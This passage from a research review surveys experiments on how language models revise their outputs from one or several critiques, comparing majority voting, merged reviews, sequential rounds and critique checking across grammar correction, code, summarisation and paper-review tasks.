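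The effect of self-review also depends on answer format. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) gave six models the same questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form and had them review their answers for up to five rounds. Open-ended answers improved in the first one or two rounds, then levelled off or declined as the models began to replace right answers with wrong ones. Multiple-choice answers rarely changed, which preserved the right ones but also left most of the wrong ones uncorrected.

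This seems to contradict GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA, where it changed a large share of its correct answers. The instructions probably explain more of that collapse than the format does. Rahmani and colleagues asked the models to review and refine their earlier answers, without requiring a separate critique. A prompt that implies an answer is wrong can lead a model to change any answer, including one chosen from a short list.

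### Revising with feedback known to be correct

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested how well models revise when the critique can't be wrong. They gave 19 models writing tasks with requirements that a program could check, and used that program as the critic. After each draft, the program listed every requirement the draft still broke, and the model could revise up to eight times.

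There were 480 tasks of each type. The length tasks required the model to write an exact number of words, from 10 to 500, and include a few given words or phrases. The program gave the model the exact number of words to add or delete. The vocabulary tasks required certain words to appear, sometimes at a set position or at the end of a sentence. The sentence tasks fixed the number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence.

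Mean success over the three types ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an average of 55.5% across all 19 models. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 92.8%, so the strongest models nearly always succeeded in acting on exact feedback. Larger models did not always do better. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B reached 56.0%.

The length tasks were the hardest on average. The table shows the share of these tasks that six of the models had completed after different numbers of revisions.

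| Model | First draft | One revision | Three revisions | Eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 84.3% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 84.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 25.1% | 63.9% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 41.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 3.1% | 10.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

Even the best models usually missed the target on their first revision. They eventually succeeded because the program kept measuring the error and signaled when to stop. A self-generated critique can't do either reliably. Exact word counts are also an unusually hard test, because language models process text in fragments that don't always match whole words. On the sentence tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met every requirement in 96.5% of first drafts and 99.8% after one revision.

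Better first drafts do not explain the gaps between models. When four of the smaller models revised the same drafts on 240 length tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 76% to 85% of the time and the other three 8% to 34%. Llama even did better with the other models' drafts than with its own.

In another test, Jiang, Liu and colleagues kept a draft fixed and changed only the number of words that the feedback asked the model to add or remove. Each model had its own pattern of error, which recurred on new texts. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything between removing 10 words and adding 20. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently more precise. Training to follow instructions made Llama 3.1 8B much better at deletions but made Qwen3 8B more likely to leave the length unchanged.

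Models in failed runs often repeated an earlier draft exactly. This happened in 84.8% of failed runs on the length tasks, 78.7% on the vocabulary tasks and 90.2% on the sentence tasks. Runs with more repetition in the first four revisions were also much less likely to succeed in the last four, even after adjusting for how far the draft was from the target. Jiang, Liu and colleagues extended 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded, ten of them with Llama 3.1 8B.

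The model may repeat itself because it keeps rereading its earlier attempts. To test this, the experimenters took runs that had begun to repeat and deleted the earlier dialogue, leaving the task, the current draft and the latest feedback. On the length tasks, this raised the chance that the next draft would be new by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. More of the edits also went in the right direction. But the final success rate rose by only 10.8 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and by 5.0 points for GLM, to 8.3%.

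The effect varied even more across nine other combinations of model and task. Deleting the dialogue changed the chance of a new draft by between −61 and +36 points, while final success generally changed by only a few points. A developer who applies critiques one after another might therefore get some benefit from starting each revision in a fresh conversation, but this is unlikely to make a model that revises poorly revise well.

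### Correct feedback on harder problems

The program's feedback in those experiments was complete, but the tasks involved little reasoning. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested revision on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. A model attempted each question, and GPT-4.1 mini, which had been given the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, wrote feedback on every wrong attempt. A filter hid the final answer wherever it appeared in the feedback. The model could try up to ten times and never had to revisit a right answer, so its accuracy could not fall.

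All the models improved, mostly in the first two to four attempts, then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below that level. On GPQA, the shortfall was 3 to 8 points. The remaining errors most often occurred because the model failed to use clear and accurate feedback.

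More informative feedback still helped a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when it learned only that its answer was wrong. Telling models to avoid their previous wrong answers and increasing the randomness of their output also helped, but neither eliminated the shortfall. Different models got stuck on different questions, and their confidence did not explain which ones. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the shortfall may be out of date.

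*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models had much more trouble finding errors than applying feedback. The benchmark has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem comes with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, which GPT-4.1 uses to grade the answer. In one condition, a model could revise its answer over five turns with no feedback. In another, it received the checklist items that its last answer had failed.

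Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and reached 31.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. Among the leading companies' reasoning models, the change ranged from −0.8 to +2.6 points. When given the items they had failed, most of the companies' models and most open models with at least 70 billion parameters scored above 90% by the fifth turn. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B gained only 28.7 points, so it had trouble applying feedback as well as finding errors.

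These figures exaggerate how much a perfect self-critic could achieve. Lee and colleagues wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so a failed item may contain information the model did not have. The condition without feedback also did not require the model to write a critique. But the benchmark can reveal only some of the checklist items, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved substantially as it received more of them. This is the closest these experiments come to showing a benefit from combining critiques, because each additional true point improved the revision.

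The results probably differ from those in *Feedback Friction* because the feedback required different kinds of changes. A failed checklist item often names something the answer should contain, and the model can add it. When a comment identifies a wrong step in a mathematical proof, the model still has to work out the right step and everything that follows from it. Critiques that include a workable correction should therefore be easier to act on than those that only point to the fault.

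### Where extra critiques can raise the fix rate

The benefit of extra critiques depends on which of the two abilities is weaker. Suppose that a critique finds a given error with probability p, and that the reviser corrects a reported error with probability e. The chance that one critique leads to a correction is p × e. With N independent critiques under the union rule, it becomes

(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) × e.

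The share of errors corrected can never exceed e, however many critiques the model writes. If p is 0.3 and e is 0.9, one critique corrects 27% of the errors and five correct 75%. If p is 0.9 and e is 0.3, one critique also corrects 27%, but five correct only 30%. These two systems would look the same in an experiment that measured only the result of a single critique. Overlap between critiques reduces the benefit in the first system. If five critiques find only as much as two independent ones would, they correct 46% of the errors.

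Large models on RefineBench resemble the first system, because they correct most faults once they know about them. Extra critiques could help them by finding faults that earlier ones missed, but not if every critique misses the same items. The weaker models on the length tasks resemble the second system. They already had a complete and correct list of faults, so another critique could not have helped. For some of them, such as Llama 3.1 8B, further revisions were far more useful, but only with a reliable check on each result.

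Neither the formula nor the experiments that supplied correct feedback cover false points. A reviser that carries out every correct instruction may carry out wrong ones just as reliably. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the large reviser ignored nine misleading critiques that a small one followed, but it received only one critique at a time. A reviser could be more likely to follow a false objection when several critiques repeat it.

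## Experiments that vary the number of critiques

The most direct test would give a reviser one critique, then several, and keep everything else the same. Few experiments do exactly that. In some, the critic has special training or each added critique comes from a different model. In others, researchers score the critiques without producing revisions. The experiments also use different aggregation rules, and the p and q model predicts that the same critic can make a revision worse under the union rule but better under the majority rule.

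### Majority voting on individual edits

Chang and colleagues' system for correcting Chinese grammar gives the most detailed results. A reviser model (Qwen3-8B in most tests) first tries to correct a sentence. A critic then compares the attempt with the original and looks for errors the attempt missed, correct text it changed, and errors it fixed incorrectly.

The critic independently writes N critiques of the same attempt, with some randomness. The reviser then produces N separate revisions, and a program keeps only the edits that appear in more than half of them. An edit is an insertion, deletion or replacement of characters, and two edits count as the same only if they have the same type, position and content. Chang and colleagues vote on edits because two critiques can give the same advice in different words.

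In one example, a ministry plans to enact "electronic registration" of diplomas, where the grammar requires "an electronic registration system". The attempted correction does not fix this error and needlessly rewords a phrase about dealing a fatal blow to fake diplomas. Suppose the critic writes four critiques, and three of the resulting revisions add "system" while two restore the original phrase. The program adds "system" but does not restore the phrase, because two out of four is not a majority.

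The table gives the results for one to six critiques. Precision is the share of edits that match a reference correction, and recall is the share of the reference edits that the system made. The F0.5 score combines them and gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall).

The last column is for a version of the reviser that Chang and colleagues had already trained to correct grammar.

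| Critiques | Votes an edit needs | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F0.5, trained reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 47.62 | 42.22 | 46.44 | 54.46 |
| 2 | 2 | 55.20 | 36.68 | 50.14 | 55.48 |
| 3 | 2 | 53.44 | 41.75 | 50.60 | 55.57 |
| 4 | 3 | 54.78 | 39.98 | 51.01 | 56.17 |
| 5 | 3 | 53.78 | 42.53 | 51.08 | 55.88 |
| 6 | 4 | 52.67 | 40.77 | 49.77 | 56.19 |

The second critique added 3.7 points to the untrained reviser's score. The next three together added less than one point, and the sixth lowered the score. Between one critique and five, precision rose by about six points while recall hardly changed, so the vote mostly removed bad edits. In the p and q model, voting makes flaws that a critic usually finds more likely to be repaired and other flaws less likely. These two effects on recall probably cancelled out here.

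The model may also explain why the gain levelled off so early. If the critic proposes a particular bad edit 5% of the time, a majority vote over three critiques accepts it only 0.7% of the time, so a fourth or fifth critique can remove little more. A bad edit that the critic proposes most of the time will usually survive the vote, no matter how many critiques the critic writes.

Recall is lower for even numbers of critiques because a strict majority is then harder to reach. An edit needs both votes when there are two critiques and four votes when there are six, but only three when there are five. This explains some of the drop at six critiques. Precision also fell, though, which a stricter threshold should not cause, so some of the drop may be chance. When Chang and colleagues used six critiques throughout and varied only the number of votes an edit needed, thresholds near half gave the best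 results.

The experiment lacks a useful control that generates several revisions from the same critique, so some of the gain could come from averaging out random variation in the reviser. That variation was probably small. When Chang and colleagues sampled 16 first attempts per sentence from Qwen3-8B, they got only 1.16 different ones on average. The trained reviser did not use random sampling, and it still gained up to 1.7 points from extra critiques.

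### Parallel critiques compared with successive rounds

Chang and colleagues also had the critic and reviser take turns for up to four rounds. The table compares this approach with four parallel critiques, and with four separate chains of rounds whose final versions go to a majority vote. The token counts, which measure the fragments of text a model writes, include both critiques and revisions.

| Method | F0.5 | Tokens per sentence | F0.5, trained reviser | Tokens, trained reviser |
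|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 19.03 | 45 | 52.48 | 45 |
| Up to four rounds in sequence | 50.81 | 144 | 54.61 | 77 |
| Four parallel critiques, majority vote | 51.01 | 294 | 56.17 | 153 |
| Both | 53.64 | 446 | 56.94 | 181 |

For the untrained reviser, successive rounds did about as well as parallel critiques and took half as much text because the process stops once the critic accepts a sentence. Later rounds tend to raise recall by catching errors that earlier critiques missed, while voting tends to raise precision. This is probably why combining the two methods did best.

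Weaker revisers gained more from extra rounds. Qwen2.5, an older model, scored 39.04 after one round and 46.27 after six. The trained reviser gained about two points in the first round, and its score only fluctuated after that. The critic had accepted 97% of the trained reviser's sentences by the second round, but it still rejected more than 30% of the sentences from Qwen2, the oldest model, after six rounds.

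The critic sometimes kept requesting changes after the sentence was already right. In a sentence about core technologies and national security, it correctly flagged a missing phrase, but then repeatedly requested swaps between two acceptable completions, "a foundation for" and "a safeguard for". Parallel voting could instead leave the phrase missing, because edits must match exactly and neither wording would get a majority if the critiques split evenly between them.

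### The role of the critic's training

These gains come from a trained critic rather than pure self-critique. Chang and colleagues trained the critic on 253,223 examples, for which a larger model compared attempted corrections with the reference answers and wrote critiques. They kept only the critiques that led Qwen3-8B to exactly the reference correction. The critic is not given the reference answers when it is used, but it has learned from thousands of them what kinds of edits they contain, which the reviser in the main test has not.

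When an untrained Qwen3-8B was the critic, one critique lowered the score from 19.03 to 15.87. Recall fell from 11.53 to 8.42 and precision from 22.73 to 20.37, so the revisions contained fewer of the right edits and a larger share of wrong ones. The content of the critiques also mattered. When the trained critic could only tell the reviser whether its answer was right or wrong, the score was 18.50, slightly below the first attempt's.

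Chang and colleagues combined several critiques only with the trained critic. Voting among the untrained critic's critiques might have limited the damage by discarding its less consistent suggestions, but their results don't show whether this would have produced a better sentence than the first attempt.

Even the trained system did not beat every method that works without critiques. On two test sets, the combination of rounds and voting scored 61.69 and 63.16, while EARM, a system that writes 16 corrections and ranks them, scored 65.04 and 64.59. Chang and colleagues point out that EARM uses much more computation in this mode. When EARM wrote only one correction, it scored slightly lower than their system.

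### Several reviews from one untrained model

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) comes closer to testing self-generated critiques by using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role on 105 programming problems. The model wrote a program and then revised it after one or more reviews, without running any tests. The final program was then scored on hidden tests.

| Method | Problems solved | Hard problems solved (of 57) |
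|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | 35 |
| One self-critique | 77% | 35 |
| One separate reviewer | 77% | 36 |
| Two reviewers, union rule | 75% | 34 |
| Three reviewers and a meta-reviewer | 82% | 39 |
| One reviewer and a critic of the review | 87% | 43 |

The model solved two fewer problems with two reviewers than with one. A difference this small could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the second review helped. One review had not helped either, so the p and q model would predict no gain from a second.

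Both of the successful methods check the reviews before the model revises its program. In the first, three reviewers each accept or reject the program and give their reasons. A meta-reviewer reads all three reviews and the program, then makes a decision and writes a single set of suggestions. In the second, a critic checks whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The reviewer and the critic exchange comments until they agree or reach five rounds, and then the model revises the program.

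The result supports checking critiques before acting on them, but it doesn't show how much of the ten-point gain came from the check. Both methods can repeat the process after a revision, while the methods with one or two reviewers allow only one revision. Qiu and Gill also did not compare the methods at equal compute or test a vote among several independently written programs.

The same check helped less on larger tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, resolved 71.6% of 500 real software issues without review, 72.6% with three reviewers and a meta-reviewer, and 75.2% with one reviewer and a critic. The setup with one reviewer and a critic used about 4.5 times as many tokens as no review. The agent could use tools in this test, so its reviews were not purely self-generated.

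A false point could still pass the check. One issue asked for a new option for printing table headers, and the agent solved it without review in a 24-line change. In the reviewed version, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a separate reading function, which the issue had not mentioned, and the critic did not object. The agent then added a reading function and removed an existing setting, although the issue required neither, and its change failed the hidden tests.

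Qiu and Gill also compared reviews of 100 real code changes with human reviewers' comments, using the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. One reviewer scored 0.495, two scored 0.503, and three with a meta-reviewer scored 0.501. A reviewer paired with a critic scored 0.457, partly because the critic dropped objections after confident replies that cited no code. When Qiu and Gill required evidence for each disagreement, the pair's score rose to 0.533. They rewrote the instructions after studying failures on the same 100 changes, so the new score may be somewhat inflated.

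### Pasting every critique into the prompt

*N-Critics*, from 2023, is an early test of giving the reviser all the critiques at once. In one experiment, models continued 1,700 prompts from a collection designed to draw out offensive text. The revised text became less toxic as *N-Critics* added critics, but the improvement levelled off after four. The full system reduced the average toxicity score of one 13-billion-parameter model from 0.213 to 0.068. An external toxicity scorer helped assess the outputs, and revision stopped once toxicity fell below 10%. This made the task easier than revising from self-generated critiques alone, because the system had a fairly reliable signal for when to stop.

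A second experiment used trivia questions. Llama-70b wrote the answers, and the critics were Llama-70b itself and WizardLM-70b, a variant of the same model with different training. Accuracy rose as the number of critics went from none to two, and the full system raised exact matches with the correct answer from 73.2% to 78.0%. During development, the researchers had also tried smaller models as critics, but these did not help or even made the answers worse. The gains therefore come from adding critics already known to be useful. Adding untested critics could produce a smaller gain or a loss.

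Extra critiques did harm sooner in creative writing. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) gave several copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model their own personas, such as a humanistic or an ecological writer, and had them write short science-fiction stories. Each copy commented on the others' drafts, then revised its own using all the comments it received. GPT-4o scored the stories on five qualities, including character depth and the logic of the imagined world.

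Three writers gave the best results overall, and adding more lowered all five scores. Li and colleagues suggest "feedback dilution" as the likely cause. With three writers, each draft receives comments from two others, so scores fell once each draft received a third set. But a larger group also adds personas and gives each writer more drafts to review, so the experiment does not isolate the number of critiques. A larger model might handle more comments.

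### Merging critiques or choosing one

*CritiFusion* (Chen, Ni and Yang, 2025) tests committees of one to five language models in a system that improves computer-generated images. A vision model first notes what seems missing or wrong in a draft image. Each committee member turns the user's request and these notes into short descriptions of what the image should contain. Another model merges the descriptions, removing duplicates, resolving conflicts and putting the most important points first. The image generator then partly redraws the image.

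The table shows three automatic scores designed to predict which images people prefer. The top row comes from a separate test with the same image generator but no committee.

| Committee members | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.27 | 0.286 | 1.072 |
| 1 | 22.27 | 0.288 | 0.972 |
| 2 | 22.68 | 0.282 | 1.005 |
| 3 | 22.80 | 0.297 | 1.010 |
| 4 | 22.95 | 0.300 | 1.051 |
| 5 | 23.13 | 0.291 | 1.076 |

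The first committee member left PickScore unchanged, but each further member, up to five, raised it. HPSv2 went up and down. ImageReward fell with the first member and then rose steadily, so a committee of five scored almost the same as no committee. A curve that starts at one critique can therefore overstate the benefit of extra critiques, because part of the rise may only undo harm done by the first. The committee's task is also closer to adding detail to the request than to criticising the image.

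In *SWR-Bench*, a model merged up to ten code reviews, with instructions to keep valid points and discard mistaken ones. Merging raised F1 by as much as 43.67% relative to a single review, mostly by catching more of the real problems. Nobody revised the code, so the experiment can't show how much the remaining false points would have harmed a revision.

Another approach is to revise with only one of the critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a model wrote N critiques of its answer, scored each for helpfulness and revised the answer using only the highest-scoring one. Revisions improved as N grew. Revising with a critique seemed to beat revising without one only when the model selected the critique this way. This method avoids giving the reviser conflicting advice, but it loses any valid point found only in the rejected critiques. It also depends on the model's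 ability to recognise a good critique, which Saunders and colleagues had specifically trained.

### Checking criticisms instead of adding more

*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to use extra computation on AI reviews of scientific papers. Both started with E3, a system that finds a large share of a paper's problems. One version repeated E3's search for problems until it had used about three times as many model calls as the original. EquiReview-R, the team's own system, used the same number of calls as the repeated search, but mainly to check the criticisms E3 had already made.

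For each criticism, EquiReview-R collects the strongest evidence for and against it from the paper and states what would settle the matter. It then keeps the criticism, narrows it, merges it with another or removes it. After that, it searches for missed problems twice, once without seeing the existing review and once with the review, to look for gaps in it.

The table shows results for 271 papers that Zhang and colleagues did not use to develop the system. A criticism counts as serious and unsupported if it could affect a paper's main claims but judges thought the review should remove or substantially narrow it. Coverage is the share of known issues that the review raised.

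| System | Model calls per paper | Papers with a serious unsupported criticism | Papers with a serious omission | Coverage | Criticisms per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 8.0 | 15.5% | 14.4% | 95.4% | 17.6 |
| E3 with more searching | 23.7 | 17.3% | 13.7% | 96.1% | 21.9 |
| EquiReview-R | 23.5 | 8.1% | 12.5% | 95.1% | 12.9 |

Tripling the number of calls that searched for more problems removed a serious omission from a net two papers or so, but added a serious unsupported criticism to about five. Those numbers are too small to show that the extra searching did harm. Checking had a much clearer benefit. It cut the number of papers with a serious unsupported criticism from about 42 to 22, while coverage stayed almost the same. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the checking step from their system, the rate rose from 8.1% to 14.2%.

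A test with planted problems gave a similar result. E3 with more searching found 96.7% of the planted problems and raised false concerns about 10.8% of the matching papers without planted problems. EquiReview-R found 95.8% and raised false concerns about 3.3%. The check therefore removed many more false points than true ones, whereas a majority vote would drop any valid point that only one critique makes.

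Models also did the judging, which weakens the evidence. Two versions of GPT-5.6 assessed each criticism separately, and a third decided the 30.3% of cases where they disagreed. The first two had an agreement score of 0.74 on whether a criticism was valid but only 0.52 on how much it mattered. All three belong to one model family, so they may share mistakes. The experiment also didn't include revising the papers, so it can't show whether the shorter reviews would lead to better ones.

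Studies of other kinds of review also found that extra reviewers worked better when their comments were checked. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), three reviewers caught more of the important bugs than one did, but also raised more false alarms. The three-reviewer system improved significantly when another model call validated the comments.

*AstroReview* (2025) describes a system that reviews proposals for telescope time. With more than two reviewers, the comments became highly repetitive and added little. Merging two reviewers' reports made the system's decisions only slightly more accurate, and accuracy was highest after the researchers added a reliability check. Even with that check, the system judged only 46% of deliberately weakened proposals correctly, which is worse than guessing. A check by another model call can therefore miss many flaws itself.

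### Scaling to 64 critiques

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested far more critiques than the other studies here. They trained critics to judge solutions to mathematics problems and to give advice that leads to correct revisions. They then combined up to 64 critiques to decide whether solutions were right. Performance rose by about 4% on AIME25, the 2025 edition of the American competition, but barely changed on a set of olympiad problems. They suggest that the olympiad problems may have been too hard for the model that wrote the solutions.

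This test measures judging, and better judging does not always produce better revisions. In an earlier experiment, Tang and colleagues trained a critic on examples of good critiques, which raised its judging accuracy on AIME25 from 51.8% to 80.6%. However, the accuracy of the revised solutions rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Many critiques had the right verdict but poor reasoning, or located an error without explaining how to correct it. Further training that also rewarded successful revisions raised the accuracy of revised solutions to 21.2%. A vote among 64 critiques can make the verdict more reliable, but revising the solution still requires a usable correction.

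### How the gain changes as critiques are added

| Experiment | How it combined critiques | Number tested | Effect of adding more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, grammar | Majority vote on edits | 1 to 6 critiques | Large gain at two, little after three |
| Qiu and Gill, programs | Union rule | 1 and 2 reviewers | No gain |
| *N-Critics*, toxicity | All in one prompt | 0 to 4 critics | Gain that levels off after four |
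| Li and colleagues, stories | All in one prompt | Varying number of writers | Decline after three writers |
| Chen and colleagues, images | Merged by a model | 1 to 5 models | Two scores rise, one fluctuates |
| *SWR-Bench*, code reviews | Merged by a model | 1 to 10 reviews | More real problems found |
| Tang and colleagues, verdicts | Combined into a verdict | Up to 64 critiques | Small gain on one test, almost none on another |

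Much of the difference between these curves comes from what the researchers measured. The number of problems found keeps rising for longer, because ten reviews can still find problems that five missed. The quality of a revision also depends on the false points in the reviews and on how well the reviser handles a long list of advice. In most experiments that scored a revision, the gain had levelled off or reversed by about the fourth critic.

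The aggregation rule also affects how many critiques can be added before revisions stop improving, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to rank the rules. None of them compared the union rule, the majority rule and a merged summary using the same critiques and the same reviser. Chang and colleagues came closest when they varied the voting threshold.

Several of the curves also don't separate the effect of adding critics from the effect of using different ones. *N-Critics* and *CritiFusion* added a different model at each step, so a rise could occur because the new critic was better than the earlier ones. *Mirror in the Model* (2025) has the same problem. It describes a system that designs advertising banners and has up to five evaluators vote on them. The banners improved and became more consistent as evaluators were added, but each evaluator judged a different quality. Removing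 the evaluator for brand consistency, which checked things like whether the logo was intact, lowered the scores most, while removing the evaluator for wording made little difference.

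## Experiments with feedback on several qualities at once

In the p and q model, acting on a true point always improves the draft. Real edits have side effects, so a revision can be worse than the draft even when every point in the critiques is true. In an example from *ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a tourist with a bad cough asks to see a doctor, and a receptionist charges a registration fee of 7 yuan. A summary of the conversation ends with "The internist agrees to see him for a fee of 7 yuan." One critique flags this sentence as inaccurate, another flags it as unimportant, and a third lists the registration fee as missing.

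Deleting the sentence removes the inaccuracy but also the only mention of the fee, which should be in the summary according to one critique. Writing "The registration fee is 7 yuan" instead satisfies all three critiques, so they conflict only if the reviser chooses the wrong edit. Other conflicts have no such solution. If one critique calls for cutting a text to 50 words and another calls for adding six facts, the reviser may have to ignore one.

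Voting does not help in either case, because each point is usually raised by only one critic when the critics check different qualities. The union rule keeps every point, but the reviser then has to find compatible edits.

### Feedback on one quality or on three

Yun and colleagues tested this with summaries of documents from nine domains, scoring each summary on three qualities. Faithfulness is the share of a summary's sentences that contain no factual error. Completeness is the share of the document's key facts that appear in the summary. Conciseness is the share of sentences that contain at least one key fact. Suppose a summary has five sentences, each with a different one of the document's ten key facts, and one sentence gives a wrong date. Deleting that sentence raises faithfulness from 80% to 100% but lowers completeness from 50% to 40%. Correcting the date raises faithfulness by the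 same amount without lowering completeness.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B critiqued and revised summaries written by other models, so the critiques were not quite self-generated. It first flagged sentences that seemed inaccurate or unimportant and listed key facts that seemed to be missing. It then explained each point and rewrote the summary. GPT-4o scored the results. The table shows the original scores, followed by the change from each kind of revision.

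| Feedback given to the reviser | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 | 66.9 |
| Faithfulness only | +2.7 | −0.5 | +4.0 | +2.1 |
| Completeness only | +2.4 | +15.6 | +2.6 | +6.9 |
| Conciseness only | −1.3 | −2.2 | +9.9 | +2.2 |
| All three in turn, new prompt each time | +0.4 | +5.1 | +8.4 | +4.7 |
| All three in turn, one conversation | +0.9 | +6.8 | +3.6 | +3.8 |
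| All three in one prompt | +2.1 | +9.6 | +7.2 | +6.3 |
| All three in one prompt, reviser trained to question them | +4.7 | +13.6 | +7.0 | +8.4 |

Feedback on conciseness alone lowered both completeness and faithfulness. The loss of completeness is the more reliable result, because when Yun and colleagues scored the summaries with two other automatic methods, completeness fell again but faithfulness rose slightly. Two existing systems that correct only factual errors also lowered completeness, by 2.6 and 3.6 points, while raising faithfulness by about 3 points.

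Completeness feedback had no such drawback, and on its own it raised the average more than combining all three kinds of feedback in one prompt. The original summaries contained fewer than half of the key facts, so completeness had the most room to improve. The scoring also helped, because a sentence that supplies a missing key fact counts as concise by definition, so adding one can raise both the completeness and conciseness scores. With a strict word limit, there would be more of a trade-off between the two.

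Compared with completeness feedback alone, the combined prompt made the summaries more concise (83.6 against 79.0) but less complete (56.0 against 62.0), and it did not raise the average across the qualities. A developer who cares most about one quality may therefore get better results with fewer kinds of critique.

### The order of the feedback

In the two sequential versions, the model dealt with faithfulness first, then completeness, then conciseness. Both gained less than the combined prompt, even though they used three revisions instead of one.

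Yun and colleagues then used more accurate feedback, from the larger Llama 3.1 70B, and varied its order. With a new prompt for each step, completeness reached 63.2 when completeness feedback came last, but only 55.3 when conciseness feedback came last. A final conciseness step can delete facts that an earlier step added. The gap in completeness between the best and worst orders was 7.9 points with separate prompts, 4.8 when all the steps shared one conversation, and 1.5 when a single prompt combined all the feedback. Faithfulness and conciseness never varied by more than 2 points.

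These results weaken the case against sequential revision. Averaged over the three qualities, the sequential version with new prompts scored 73.3 with conciseness last and 76.1 with completeness last. The combined prompt scored between 75.5 and 76.7, depending on the order of the feedback. Much of the sequential version's disadvantage in the main experiment therefore probably came from putting conciseness last. The combined prompt still uses less compute, and it works nearly as well when the developer does not know the best order.

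### A reviser that questions the feedback

Some of the feedback in the main experiment was wrong. When the critic was the 70B model instead of the 8B one, the combined prompt's faithfulness score rose from 80.1 to 83.3 and its completeness score from 56.0 to 60.0. Even the less accurate feedback produced better summaries than the originals, though it could seriously damage individual summaries.

In one such case, a nine-sentence summary of a news story about a legal settlement had one factual error, giving 1888 instead of 1988 as the year a doctor started a job. The critic flagged six sentences as inaccurate and four as unimportant. Given all the feedback in one prompt, the reviser identified the wrong year but deleted the whole sentence, along with the three others flagged as unimportant. Faithfulness and conciseness rose to 100%, while completeness fell from 71% to 57%.

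ReFeed is the same 8B model after training on about 7,700 examples in which a larger model considers all the feedback together, checks each point against the document, and reconsiders any edit that would harm another quality. Yun and colleagues kept only examples in which the revision improved all three scores. On the settlement story, ReFeed rejected five of the six accuracy complaints and corrected the year. It also left out a sentence about the doctor's patients, although it had labeled that sentence important in its written reasoning.

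ReFeed raised the average score from 66.9 to 76.7. The untrained model with the combined prompt reached 72.5, and each sequential version reached about 69. Human graders confirmed the ranking on 15% of the documents.

When Yun and colleagues trained the same model on examples that simply accepted the feedback, it scored lower than with no training, so training alone does not explain the gain. But the larger model that wrote ReFeed's examples had also seen an especially good summary of each document, so questioning the feedback was not the only difference. With the same instructions and no extra training, that larger model did slightly better than ReFeed, so a strong model may need only an instruction to check the critiques and watch for side effects.

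### A separate critic for each kind of error

An earlier system, *MAF* (Nathani, Wang and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to self-generated critiques. A model solved school mathematics problems by writing short programs. A Python interpreter checked each program's syntax, and separate calls to the language model looked for unclear variable names, redundant information, commonsense errors and missing steps.

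The model revised its program immediately after the syntax check and again after the critique of variable names. It pooled the other three critiques into one revision. Nathani and colleagues handled variable names separately because those critiques can conflict with others. If another critique refers to a variable by its old name while the reviser is renaming it, the revised program may not run. Pooling the rest saved model calls.

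On 500 problems with irrelevant details added, this method raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 72.0% to 77.8%, compared with 76.0% for Self-Refine. On a reading comprehension test, it lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.9%.

Nathani and colleagues compared ways of applying the critiques on 100 of the mathematics problems. ChatGPT solved 73 without revision, 78 with the mixed method, 73 when it made a separate revision for each critique, and 69 when it pooled all the critiques. GPT-3.5 solved 71 without revision and 66 or 67 with each of the three methods, so all three lowered its score. Nathani and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 often reported errors that did not exist.

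Pooling seems to have hurt ChatGPT mainly by turning right answers into wrong ones. In another test, where revision stopped as soon as an answer was right, all three methods solved 80 or 81 problems. The comparison is not exact, because that test also allowed more rounds of revision.

Some critics helped more than others. Removing the redundancy critic reduced the number of problems solved from 79 to 70, probably because these problems contained irrelevant details for it to catch. Removing the common-sense critic reduced it to 73, while removing the critic for variable names or the one for missing steps made no difference. The samples are small, and the complete system scored 78 in one comparison and 79 in the other.

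Having several critics also makes it harder to know when to stop. After one critic finds no missing steps, a revision that removes redundant text may still delete a necessary step. Nathani and colleagues therefore fixed the number of rounds at two instead of stopping when a critic found no problems.

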